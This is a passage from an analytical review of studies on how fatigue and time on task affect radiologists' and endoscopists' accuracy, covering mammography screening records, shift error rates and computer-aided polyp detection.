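Eleven of the 12 readers did worse after the night shift. As a group, the 12 found 108 of 180 fractures, compared with 124 in the daytime session, and their false alarms rose from 4 to 7 out of 60. If they had only become more reluctant to report a fracture, false alarms would have fallen too. The pattern therefore looks like a real loss of discrimination, though three extra false alarms are weak evidence. One faculty member's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.942 to 0.678. Without that person, the average decline among faculty would have been about 0.05 instead of 0.09.

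Hanna and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. After a night shift, readers spent 36 seconds on each case, compared with 25 in the daytime session, but the extra time did not make up for the decline in their performance. They took about 15 seconds instead of 11 to first look directly at the fracture. When they missed a fracture, they had looked at it for 0.55 seconds instead of 0.69.

An ordinary day's work may affect visual search differently from night work. Hanna and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read their last five CT scans of the colon 29% faster than their first five as the working day ended. They suggest that their own readers took longer either because night workers are sleepy while day workers are impatient, or because their readers knew someone was monitoring them. In *Impact of Radiologists' Fatigue on Visual Search* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012),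 six radiologists read 15 X-rays before and after a day's work. They took a few seconds longer per case at the end of the day, but neither that change nor the change in how quickly they found fractures was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that poorer search did not explain the loss of accuracy. Six readers are too few to rule out that explanation, and Krupinski described the slower search as a finding in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* (2014).

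### Changes within a session

Comparing morning with evening leaves out what happens during the test itself, which may last an hour or more. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, went back to the data from six radiology experiments, including the fracture and chest CT studies, and asked how performance changed from the first case to the last. The table gives their estimates in percentage points. (Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity" and the correct-rejection rate "specificity", but sensitivity here always means d′.)

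| Images | Cases per session | Change in hit rate | Change in correct-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, UK readers | 27 | +15 (p < 0.001) | +8 (p = 0.015) |
| Mammograms, US readers | 50 | −7 (p = 0.4) | +7 (p = 0.6) |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 (p = 0.9) | +27 (p = 0.009) |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8 (p = 0.02) | +5 (p = 0.12) |
| Chest CT | 100 | −41 (p < 0.001) | +3 (p = 0.1) |

The 41-point fall in the CT study is much larger than the four points that residents lost between morning and evening, even allowing for the different ways of scoring accuracy. Among scans that contained a nodule, the share that readers rated as certainly clear rose from 10% in the first 25 cases to 41% in the last 25, which doesn't look like growing caution. The sequences scrolled at a preset speed, so a reader whose attention drifted could not go back. This makes the test unusually similar to Mackworth's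 clock, and perhaps a poor guide to ordinary CT reading, in which radiologists control the scrolling. Krupinski and colleagues suggested that active use of the display might reduce the effects of fatigue.

In the bone X-ray study, by contrast, readers became much better at recognising normal images during each session and no worse at finding fractures. Practice with the test is one possible reason. They still did worse at the end of the day than at the beginning.

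Readers also sped up by 9% to 23% in all four datasets that recorded time. However, none of the original experiments was designed to measure change within a session, and most used only a few case orders, so harder cases could have come late by chance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

### Signs of tiredness and actual errors

*Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)* (Chen, Sudin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that avoided the problem of case order by shuffling the cases separately for each reader. DBT is a form of X-ray imaging that shows the breast as a stack of slices and takes about twice as long to read as an ordinary mammogram. The researchers recorded the blinks of 23 readers as they worked through 40 cases, which took just under two hours on average. Longer blinks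 are a well-established sign of drowsiness in drivers.

The average blink lasted 49 milliseconds during the first case and lengthened by 0.38 milliseconds with each further case, so blinks were about 30% longer by the end. But accuracy did not change detectably with case order (p = 0.49).

This doesn't show that accuracy held steady. If a reader got 80% of cases right at the start, the study's 95% confidence interval would be compatible with anything from a fall to about 70% by the fortieth case to a rise to about 93%. A loss as large as the one in Krupinski's fracture study could easily have gone unnoticed. Reading also had to stop about every 40 minutes, typically for six minutes, while the researchers moved the large eye-tracking files to another drive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these pauses may have reduced fatigue.

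Still, the result is a reason not to treat signs of tiredness as a measure of error. An employer who wanted to use blinks that way would need to know that people make more mistakes when their blinks lengthen. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found very little research linking any measure of fatigue to missed abnormalities. Even in Krupinski's studies, where fatigue ratings rose and accuracy fell, nobody tested whether the readers who felt most tired lost the most accuracy.

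Signs of fatigue can be a poor guide to a radiologist's accuracy. A tired reader may compensate by trying harder or taking longer, at least for a while. Eye strain may cause discomfort without affecting the decision, and a reader who is wide awake can still be thinking about something else. Using a blink monitor to decide who should stop work might therefore send home some people who are reading accurately and miss others who aren't.

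### How a test differs from the clinic

These experiments use the same cases before and after work, so a decline in the evening can't be due to a different mix of patients.

But radiologists may read differently when they know they are being tested. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) tested nine experienced radiologists on mammograms they had already read in the clinic. The radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

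Cancers are also far more common in a test than in screening. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four women in every thousand screened for breast cancer in North America have it, while 19 of the 40 cases in the tomosynthesis test were cancers. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how much this might matter. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, they missed 12%, even though the session lasted about three hours. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were caught by all six readers in the laboratory.

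False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), although that difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses in the clinic mainly to the rarity of cancer there, which makes people less willing to call something a target and quicker to stop looking. The two settings also differed in other ways, so rarity may not fully explain the misses.

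Gur's radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory, while Evans's missed more cancers in the clinic. Neither study compared fresh readers with tired ones, so they don't show whether a test exaggerates or hides the effect of fatigue. A test could hide it because the change of task and the audience might restore a radiologist's attention for an hour. It could also exaggerate the effect, since no patient depends on the answers and a tired reader has less reason to keep trying. Cancers are rarer in the clinic than in tests, and laboratory decrements tend to be larger when targets are rare, which suggests that tests understate the problem. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues predict the same for radiology, unless the changes they found were just readers adapting to a test.

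Larger, more realistic tests would be hard to run. At four cancers per thousand women, a radiologist would have to read about 12,500 women's mammograms to see as many cancers as Evans's readers saw in three hours, and then read as many again when tired. Measuring the effect of fatigue at realistic cancer rates therefore requires records of routine screening, where researchers don't control the case mix.

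## Records from breast screening and radiology shifts

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used records from England's breast screening programme to follow 360 qualified readers through the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide separately whether to call her back for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. The readers were doing their ordinary work, so they set their own pace and chose when to stop.

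The programme's computer logged the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many women a reader had assessed since the last break, which they defined as at least 20 minutes without a decision. They also had a fairly reliable record of which women had cancer. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and another 2,046 developed symptoms and received a diagnosis within three years. The cancer registry may not have passed on some later diagnoses, but the record includes cancers that both readers missed.

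The analysis used only the first reader's decisions, because the second reader could often see them. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that the computer hid the first reader's decision for only 34% of women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed about 75% of the time if they could see the decision and 70% if they could not.

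### Fewer recalls and faster reading

The *recall rate*, here the share of women the first reader wanted to call back for further tests, fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.99% by the 40th woman and 3.24% by the 200th. Readers also sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds per woman to 55.1. Cancer detection showed no detectable change over the 200 women, whose cases took most readers more than two hours.

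Almost all the lost recalls were therefore false alarms, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers became more accurate as they went on. They calculate that in a programme screening 2 million women a year, the difference between 4.66% and 3.24% amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. That overstates the effect on patients, because one reader alone doesn't decide whether a woman is called back.

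It is also uncertain whether cancer detection stayed the same. For every five further women, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, this compounds to an estimated fall of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Over 200 women, the estimated fall is about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about a fifth to a 3% rise. The records rule out anything close to the 41-point drop in hit rate in the chest CT test, but they don't rule out a small loss in detection.

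Breaks raised the recall rate again. After readers had spent at least eight hours away from reading, the rate started at about 5% and fell to 3.5% by the 200th woman. When the researchers counted from any break of 20 minutes or more, it started at 4.7% and fell to 3.2%. A short break seems to have only partly returned readers to how they judged at the start of the day.

### Reversing the reading order

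The fall in recalls could have been due to differences among the women rather than a change in the readers. English centres group mammograms into batches, each from one machine on one day, and readers normally go through a batch in appointment order. If women with early appointments had more suspicious mammograms, recalls would fall over the batch even if the readers didn't change.

Recall rates could fall through a batch because the women with early appointments had more suspicious mammograms, or because the reader changes with time on task. Reading some batches in reverse order can distinguish these explanations. In a reversed batch, recalls should rise if the first is right and fall if the second is. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that recall rates and reading times fell in both orders, so differences between the women can't explain the trend.

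However, the comparison only extends to the 60th woman in a batch. To reach 200, readers went through several batches in succession, and they chose whether to continue. People who read long sessions might generally be faster and recall fewer women, but the decline remained when the researchers looked separately at sessions of at least a given length. This check doesn't account for readers who continue when they feel alert and stop when they feel tired. The findings apply to people who are free to stop, and may not hold for those whose employers require them to read 200 cases in one sitting.

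The reversed batches came from a trial with a different purpose. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had studied seven readers at one centre and found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Their study included too few cancers to tell whether detection also changed. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, then described a possible remedy for a vigilance decrement. If readers tire towards the end of a batch, two readers working in the same order will both be tired when they reach the same women's mammograms. Reversing the order for one reader would put those mammograms at the start of that reader's batch, so the pair should catch more cancers.

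The trial's software randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements: both readers went forwards, both went backwards, only the first went backwards, or only the second did. Because both readers went backwards in some control batches, a reader working in reverse couldn't tell which group the batch belonged to.

The remedy, having the two readers work in opposite orders, had no detectable effect. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) reported results for 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, and the interval excludes a gain that large. Rates of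 recall and of disagreement between readers also barely differed.

About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned, often because readers had changed the order themselves. These departures would dilute any benefit, but probably not enough to hide a large one. The batches were also short, with a median of 35 women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, and most of the decline seen in laboratory studies occurs within about that time.

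In the trial, readers' recall rate fell from 6.4% for the first woman in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth. (These figures are higher than those in the 2024 analysis, which left out the first case after each break and adjusted for age and previous screening.) The trial tested a remedy, so its null result doesn't by itself show that readers stay the same through a batch. Reversing the order changes which women a reader sees at the start, but not how many recalls the reader makes over the whole batch.

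### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that treats reading a mammogram as a series of small decisions. The reader picks out a suspicious area and flags it if the evidence there meets a criterion. Otherwise the reader moves on to another area, and declares the mammogram clear after reaching a *quitting threshold*. Researchers developed the model to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare, as radiologists did in the clinic in the study by Evans and colleagues.

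In this model, two things change with time on task. The criterion becomes stricter, so a faint shadow that would have led to a recall at nine o'clock no longer does at eleven. The quitting threshold also falls, so the reader ends the search sooner. Together these changes would produce fewer recalls and faster reading without any loss of sensitivity. In the English data, c did rise without a matching change in d′.

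Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts miss few additional cancers when they spend less time searching a mammogram, because they can sometimes sense within a quarter of a second whether it is abnormal. That first impression directs them to the most important areas, so the part of the search they skip at the end may be the least useful.

The stricter criterion matches what most laboratory studies found. Participants in experiments may be learning how rare targets are, but English readers are unlikely to be, because they must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and their recall rate rises again after a break. Expectation could still affect their decisions if a long run of normal mammograms makes the next one seem likely to be normal too.

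Several differences between the tasks may explain why detection didn't collapse, as it did for Mackworth's clock-watchers. A tumour stays on the screen until the reader has finished looking, whereas a double jump of the pointer is gone in a second. Readers can also slow down or stop, and they have good reason to care about the result. Some evidence from airport security suggests that pace matters. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 baggage screeners who controlled the timing of the images. Their performance showed little sign of a decrement when the workload was low or moderate, but it declined when the workload was high.

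### The Norwegian records

Norway's screening programme gives a less comfortable result. In *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women screened between 2012 and 2018. They counted a new batch after any gap of 15 minutes. Between the 10th and 100th positions in a batch, correct detections of cancer fell by 5%, from 4.0 to 3.8 per thousand readings. False alarms fell from 5.4% to 4.6% of readings, a drop of about 15%. (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues put it at 19%.)

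The table gives the Norwegian estimates, together with the values of d′ and c that follow from them.

| Position in batch | Cancers detected per 1,000 readings | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 86.9% | 95.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 84.8% | 96.2% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 3.4 | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

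The radiologists' sensitivity hardly changed across the 300 women, but their criterion became steadily stricter. On these figures, they missed more cancers because they required more evidence.

Readers in both countries could have produced their results by becoming slightly stricter about whom to recall. An ROC curve plots the share of cancers a reader catches against the share of healthy women the reader recalls, for every possible criterion. It is steep where the criterion is strict and nearly flat where it is lenient. A very lenient reader recalls many women with only the faintest signs, hardly any of whom have cancer, so becoming a little stricter reduces false alarms and misses almost no additional cancers. A reader who is already strict recalls fewer women with faint signs, so the same change misses more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers worked on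 a flatter part of the curve than Norwegian readers.

That may be right, but the published rates don't give it much support. English readers correctly cleared 95.7% of healthy women in the first 30 cases after a break, compared with 94.8% for Norwegian readers at the tenth position. The English readers were, if anything, slightly stricter. (The comparison is rough, because a Norwegian reader's positive score sends a case to a consensus meeting, which isn't quite the same as asking for a recall.)

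A simpler possibility is that the two countries' results barely differ. The English estimate of a 4% fall in detection over 100 women is close to Norway's 5%, although it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A criterion shift should also produce a fall of about this size. Over the English working day, the correct-rejection rate rose from 95.3% in the first 30 cases to 96.5% from the 91st onwards. If d′ stayed the same and the two bell curves are equally wide, a reader who caught 80 of every 100 cancers at first would catch about 76 later.

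Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also compare cancer detection rates in the two countries, but a slip in the units makes both rates ten times too high, at 88 per thousand women in England and 42 in Norway. Their own counts, 8,761 cancers among 1,069,566 women, come to about 8.2 per thousand. The Norwegian radiologists correctly flagged 4.2 cancers per thousand readings. Women attend every three years in England and every two in Norway, so English readers would expect to find more cancers at each visit.

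The fall in cancer detection in the Norwegian data may also be partly an artefact, because nobody randomised the order of the cases. Backmann and colleagues found 7.2 detected cancers per thousand readings in the first three positions of a batch, almost twice the rate after the 66th. They believe that radiologists sometimes read a suspicious case first because a colleague had alerted them to it. When a radiologist opened just one case, the rate was 47.7 per thousand. The researchers left the first three positions out of their models, but a few such cases could have remained at positions four to ten and inflated the early detection rate.

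The Norwegian hit rates also leave out cancers that both radiologists missed, because a miss counted only if the other radiologist flagged the case and further tests confirmed cancer. This makes all the hit rates too high and could hide a decline if two tired radiologists tend to miss the same tumours.

Reading speed may explain some of the remaining difference. The median Norwegian reading time fell from 35 seconds at position 10 to 23 seconds at position 150, compared with 36 seconds across the English sessions. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in correct detections. Norwegian radiologists still read quickly in 2024, when *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reported a median of 25 seconds.

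### Errors late in long shifts

Hospital records show a different pattern in the last hours of a long shift. Most studies of these records count *major discrepancies*, cases where a second radiologist disagrees with the first report in a way that could affect the patient's care. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study of 8,062 preliminary reports written by ten residents on long shifts. About 2% of reports from the last two hours contained a major discrepancy, compared with 1% earlier in the shift.

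The hospital then shortened the night shifts from 12 hours to 10. Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon (2011), in *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate*, reported that major discrepancies fell from 1.0% to 0.5% over the following six months, and that the peak in the final two hours disappeared. Removing those two hours, when the rate had been 1.8%, would by itself have lowered the average only to about 0.84%, assuming reports were spread evenly through the night. Shorter shifts might also have left the residents better rested all week. But this was a before-and-after comparison of a rare event with no control group, so chance or other changes at the hospital could also have contributed.

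The largest study of this kind, *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), used the 2015 quality records of a company that interprets scans remotely. The records contained 4,294 major discrepancies in 2,922,377 examinations, or 0.15%. Discrepancies were more common in longer shifts and peaked between the 10th and 12th hours. Shifts with at least one discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 across all shifts.

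Shifts with errors could have higher volumes even without any fatigue. A radiologist who reads 200 scans has ten times as many chances to make an error as one who reads 20, so shifts with errors will be busier on average even if the risk per scan never changes. If that risk is constant, the average volume of a shift containing an error is roughly the overall mean plus the variance divided by the mean. Hanna and colleagues give a mean of 67.6 and a standard deviation of 60.2, so the expected average is 67.6 + 60.2²/67.6, or about 121. The observed average was 119, so the difference in volume is not evidence that the risk per scan rises in a busy shift.

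The timing result is harder to dismiss because errors occurred nearly nine hours into a shift on average, whereas errors spread evenly over a 12-hour shift would average six. But these are error counts, and calculating rates requires knowing how many scans the radiologists read each hour. If they read more scans late in the shift, more errors would occur then even at a constant error rate.

*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) reports error rates for 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis read by 32 radiologists in their final stage of training. They made clinically important errors in 2.0% of scans by day and 3.0% at night. Within night assignments, the rate rose from 2.5% in the first half to 3.7% in the second. This rise can't be attributed to hours of reading alone, because the second half of a night is also when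 the body clock is least favourable and people have been awake longest.

Not every hospital shows the same trend. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, examined 8,338 emergency reports at a Shanghai hospital, where senior radiologists correct the work of junior ones. The correction rate fell from 28.9% in the first part of the day shift to 22.2% in the second, and from 22.9% to 19.0% at night. The workload also fell, most sharply at night, from about 30 reports an hour to 10, which may have given the junior radiologists more time for each case. The senior radiologists were also on shift when they checked the reports. They may have missed more mistakes if they were tired, so the correction rate could have fallen even if the reports had got worse.

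### An hour's reading and a twelve-hour shift

The breast screening and shift studies measure different things, so their results can both be true. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted cases since the last break, and reading even 200 women's cases took only a few hours. The shift studies counted hours since the radiologist arrived, regardless of breaks. A radiologist's accuracy could hold steady within each hour and still be lower in the eleventh hour than in the second.

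A screening reader looks for one disease in one kind of image, while a radiologist on an emergency shift may go from a head injury to a suspected appendicitis, with doctors waiting for the answer. Many of the long shifts were also at night, so sleep loss and the body clock may explain some of the extra errors. Comparing shifts of the same length that started at different times would help separate these causes from the number of hours worked.

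The CO-OPS trial provides limited evidence on whether screening readers decline over several batches in a day. Readers found cancer in 0.85% of women in batches that were both readers' first of the day, and in the same percentage in batches that both took second or later. But the median reader read only two batches a day, so few of these readings can have come at the end of a shift close to 12 hours long.

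Recall rates can rise over a day even though they fall within a session. MDedge's *Radiologist fatigue affects breast imaging interpretation* describes an American study of more than 97,000 screening mammograms by Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University. Later in the day, less experienced radiologists recalled more women and raised more false alarms. According to MDedge, the researchers knew only the time of day, not how long each radiologist had been working. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that in a subset of the English data, readers were also slightly more likely to recall women whose mammograms they saw in the evening, with no detectable difference in cancers found. Readers who recall fewer women over the course of 50 cases can evidently still start the evening more ready to recall than they started the morning, so averaging over the whole day can hide changes in both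 directions.

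## Colonoscopy records across the day, with and without computer detection

Reading a mammogram is purely visual work, but a colonoscopy is also physical. An endoscopist, who may be a doctor or a nurse, pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. The endoscopist removes any suspicious growths, called polyps, and a laboratory determines which were adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists often do several colonoscopies in a row, so hospital records can show whether they find less in the later ones. Ishibashi, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Endoscopist’s Satisfaction with the Insertion Phase of Colonoscopy*, argue that a difficult insertion tires the endoscopist and affects the inspection that follows.

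The usual measure is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Endoscopists may miss about a third of adenomas, according to the meta-analysis *One in three adenomas could be missed by white-light colonoscopy*. But the detection rate isn't a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas. It can fall because endoscopists miss more or because fewer of the later patients have adenomas. It also can't be used to tell whether endoscopists searched less well or applied a stricter criterion, like the one in the mammography records.

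### Conflicting results

The steepest decline was at a hospital in Wuhan, China. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Association Between Time*, combined 1,780 colonoscopies from two randomised trials of computer aids. They compared procedures that ended early in a morning or afternoon session with those that ended late, meaning from 11:00 or from 15:00. Among patients examined without a computer aid, the adenoma detection rate fell from 13.73% to 5.70%. (A summary box in the paper gives the direction the wrong way round.)

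The trials randomised patients to a computer aid or none, but not to a time slot. Late patients were slightly younger and less often there for screening. Lu and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for these differences, but the late figure rests on just 15 patients with adenomas out of 263. The share of patients who had only non-adenomatous polyps barely changed, from 28% early to 26% late. Tired endoscopists should overlook these harmless polyps too, so chance or remaining differences between the patients may account for part of the decline.

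England's bowel screening programme shows a much smaller decline. Lee, Rees and colleagues (2014), in *Colonoscopic factors associated with adenoma detection in a national colorectal cancer screening*, analysed 31,088 colonoscopies of people whose stool test had found blood. Endoscopists found adenomas in 47.1% of patients whose procedure started in the first half of a session and 45.5% of those whose procedure started in the second half, a difference of about one patient in 60. The decline appeared in both morning and afternoon sessions, which suggests that it depends more on time on task than on time of day.

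*Endoscopist Fatigue Estimates and Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection in a Large Community-Based Setting* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) found no decline in adenoma detection as the day went on, based on 76,445 colonoscopies by 126 gastroenterologists in northern California. The odds of finding an adenoma in the afternoon were 0.99 times those in the morning (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.03). The odds after the largest numbers of earlier procedures were also 0.99 times those in the first procedure of the day (0.94 to 1.04).

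The Californian and English results differ less than they appear to. Comparing morning with afternoon can miss a decline within each session, because the morning includes late procedures by tired endoscopists and the afternoon includes early procedures by fresh ones. The Californian analysis by number of earlier procedures avoids this problem, but its confidence interval just reaches the English estimate, an odds ratio of 0.94. The first procedure of the day may also be a poor baseline. Healio's *Endoscopist fatigue does not affect adenoma detection rate for colonoscopy* (2017) reports that detection in California rose by a relative 8% to 12% after the first screening colonoscopy, then returned to its starting level. An endoscopist who warms up and then tires could therefore perform no worse at the end of the day than at the start.

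Polyp detection may not fall even in the evening. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday including evening colonoscopy* (Thurtle, Pullinger and colleagues, 2014) compared 2,576 procedures from morning, afternoon and evening lists at a hospital in Norwich. Most of the evening endoscopists had probably already worked a full day. After adjustment, the odds of finding a polyp in the evening were 1.15 times those in the morning, but there were only 290 evening procedures and the confidence interval was 0.82 to 1.61.

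In a 2010 conference abstract on more than 100,000 screening colonoscopies, afternoon procedures were 1.14 times as likely as morning ones to find advanced lesions. Parikh, Muthukuru and colleagues (2017) cite this result in *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians*. Fatigue would lower detection, so the afternoon patients probably had more disease, unless endoscopists improve during the day. Parikh and colleagues themselves studied a flat, hard-to-see type of growth that a tired endoscopist might be expected to miss first. Detection was 3.2% in the morning and 3.0% in the afternoon, but such growths are too rare for a study of 4,151 colonoscopies to reveal a modest decline.

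The pooled studies show no clear time-of-day effect. Barakat, Panchal and Abdelfatah (2020), in *Morning vs afternoon adenoma detection rate*, combined 13 studies with about 28,000 procedures and found no significant difference in adenoma detection. Kim and Kim (2021), in *When should we perform colonoscopy to increase the adenoma detection rate?*, describe a second meta-analysis, of 16 studies, with the same result. They caution that the studies varied widely in the time allowed for each procedure and the reasons for patients' visits. The average effect across such different clinics could easily be close to zero even if detection falls later in the day at some of them.

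### Schedules, patients, laxatives and haste

Long shifts may be one reason for the differences. According to the Becker's ASC article *Study links physician fatigue to inaccurate colonoscopy reads*, doctors who worked a full day found polyps in 26% of morning procedures and 21% of afternoon ones, while those who worked half a day found them in about 27% at either time. In Norwich, endoscopists usually did one session a day with at most five colonoscopies.

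Shorter shifts don't always prevent a decline, however. In English screening, detection fell slightly even on lists of no more than four colonoscopies. *Polyps are detected more often in early colonoscopies* reports lower polyp detection in the afternoon at a second Wuhan hospital, on both half-day and full-day schedules. In a study of three-hour shifts, described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, detection held steady within the first two shifts of the day but dropped during the third.

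The most demanding schedule was at a hospital near Madrid, where some endoscopists worked from 08:00 to 20:00. In *Are We Working too Much?*, Flandes Iparraguirre, Hernández Pérez and colleagues (2025) found adenomas in 51 of 122 morning patients (42%) and 59 of 188 afternoon patients (31%). They report an odds ratio of 2.04 and a p-value below 0.001, but those counts give an odds ratio of about 1.57 (95% interval 0.98 to 2.5), which suggests an afternoon decline in detection but doesn't establish one.

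Differences between patients can lower the detection rate later in the day even if the endoscopist performs just as well. In Norwich, the raw polyp detection rate fell from 46.4% in the morning to 35.9% in the afternoon. But 54% of the morning patients came through the national screening programme, compared with 41% in the afternoon and 20% in the evening, and screening patients were much more likely to have polyps. The morning patients were also older. After Thurtle and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, the odds of detecting a polyp in the afternoon were 0.93 times the morning odds, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.18.

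Bowel preparation matters because leftover stool hides polyps. Patients used to take all their laxative the evening before, so afternoon patients waited longer and often had a less clean bowel. Some early reports of a decline in detection over the day did not account for this. In one, which NEJM Clinician summarises, polyp detection was 48.6% before 09:00 and 34.0% after 16:00. Kim and Kim cite studies that found no decline when patients took part of the laxative on the day itself. But their review lists two studies in which afternoon patients split the dose this way and detection still fell, from 23.1% to 18.3% and from 29% to 21%. Near Madrid, afternoon patients had cleaner bowels than morning patients, so poor preparation can't explain the lower afternoon detection there.

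Endoscopists may also hurry to finish. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* compared 107 endoscopists and found that detection was about 1.5 percentage points higher for each extra minute they typically spent on inspection. If the extra time causes the higher detection, inspecting for one minute less late in a session would be enough to produce the English decline, although average withdrawal times in the English data did not change over the day.

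Shorter withdrawals explain little of the decline in detection in Wuhan. Without a computer aid, the share of withdrawals that took less than six minutes, a widely used minimum, rose from 47% early in a session to 57% late. That change alone would have lowered detection only from 13.7% to about 12.9%. Even among withdrawals of six minutes or more, detection fell from 17.5% to 7.1%.

A late-running list can put an endoscopist under pressure at any hour. *Delays in colonoscopy start time are associated with reductions in adenoma detection* (2020) studied long delays at one centre and found lower detection in delayed procedures after adjusting for time of day, bowel preparation and the individual endoscopist. Time of day alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but an endoscopist whose list overruns may be both rushed and tired.

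Few of these studies measured fatigue itself. Kim and Kim describe one that used a questionnaire and found lower detection among endoscopists who reported more fatigue. In another, detection was 24% lower after a night when the endoscopist had performed an emergency procedure, but being on call without one made no difference. This suggests the cause was lost sleep, which shorter procedure lists wouldn't fix.

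### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera's video during the procedure and marks suspected polyps on the screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 20%, mainly by finding very small growths. If tired endoscopists overlook polyps visible on the screen, the software should help most late in a session.

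The Wuhan trials seemed to confirm this. With a computer aid, the adenoma detection rate was 22.95% early in a session and 22.06% late, so the decline had almost disappeared. But Lu and colleagues had grouped together two systems, one that marked polyps and one that monitored how fast the endoscopist withdrew the camera and warned of stretches of bowel the camera had slipped past. Some patients' endoscopists used one system and some used both.

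A Montreal study, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026), found almost the opposite pattern in 1,700 colonoscopies analysed by their position in the endoscopist's day. Detection was steady without the software, but with it began much higher and fell to the unassisted level from the fourth procedure onwards. Huang and colleagues suggest that the decline reflects *alert fatigue*, in which people respond less to warnings after seeing many of them.

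In a Danish trial, detection didn't decline after noon, with or without the software. The trial, reported by Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025) in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, included 795 patients at four centres that switched the software on or off every two weeks. The table compares the three studies. "Early" and "late" mean the first and second parts of a session in Wuhan, procedures 1–3 and 4–7 in Montreal, and before and after noon in Denmark.

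| Place | Computer aid | Adenoma detection, early | Adenoma detection, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | None | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Wuhan | Polyp alerts | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Wuhan | Speed and blind-spot warnings | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Wuhan | Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| Montreal | None | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Montreal | Polyp alerts | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Denmark | None | 46.7% | 46.3% |
| Denmark | Polyp alerts | 57.7% | 61.9% |

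With polyp alerts alone, detection fell by about ten percentage points over the day in both Wuhan and Montreal. The Wuhan decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but that group had only 268 patients. In Wuhan, detection stayed steady only where the system also monitored the withdrawal of the scope. The two studies therefore agree more about alerts than their conclusions suggest, and they conflict mainly about how detection changes over the day without any aid.

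### Ignored alerts or a poorer search

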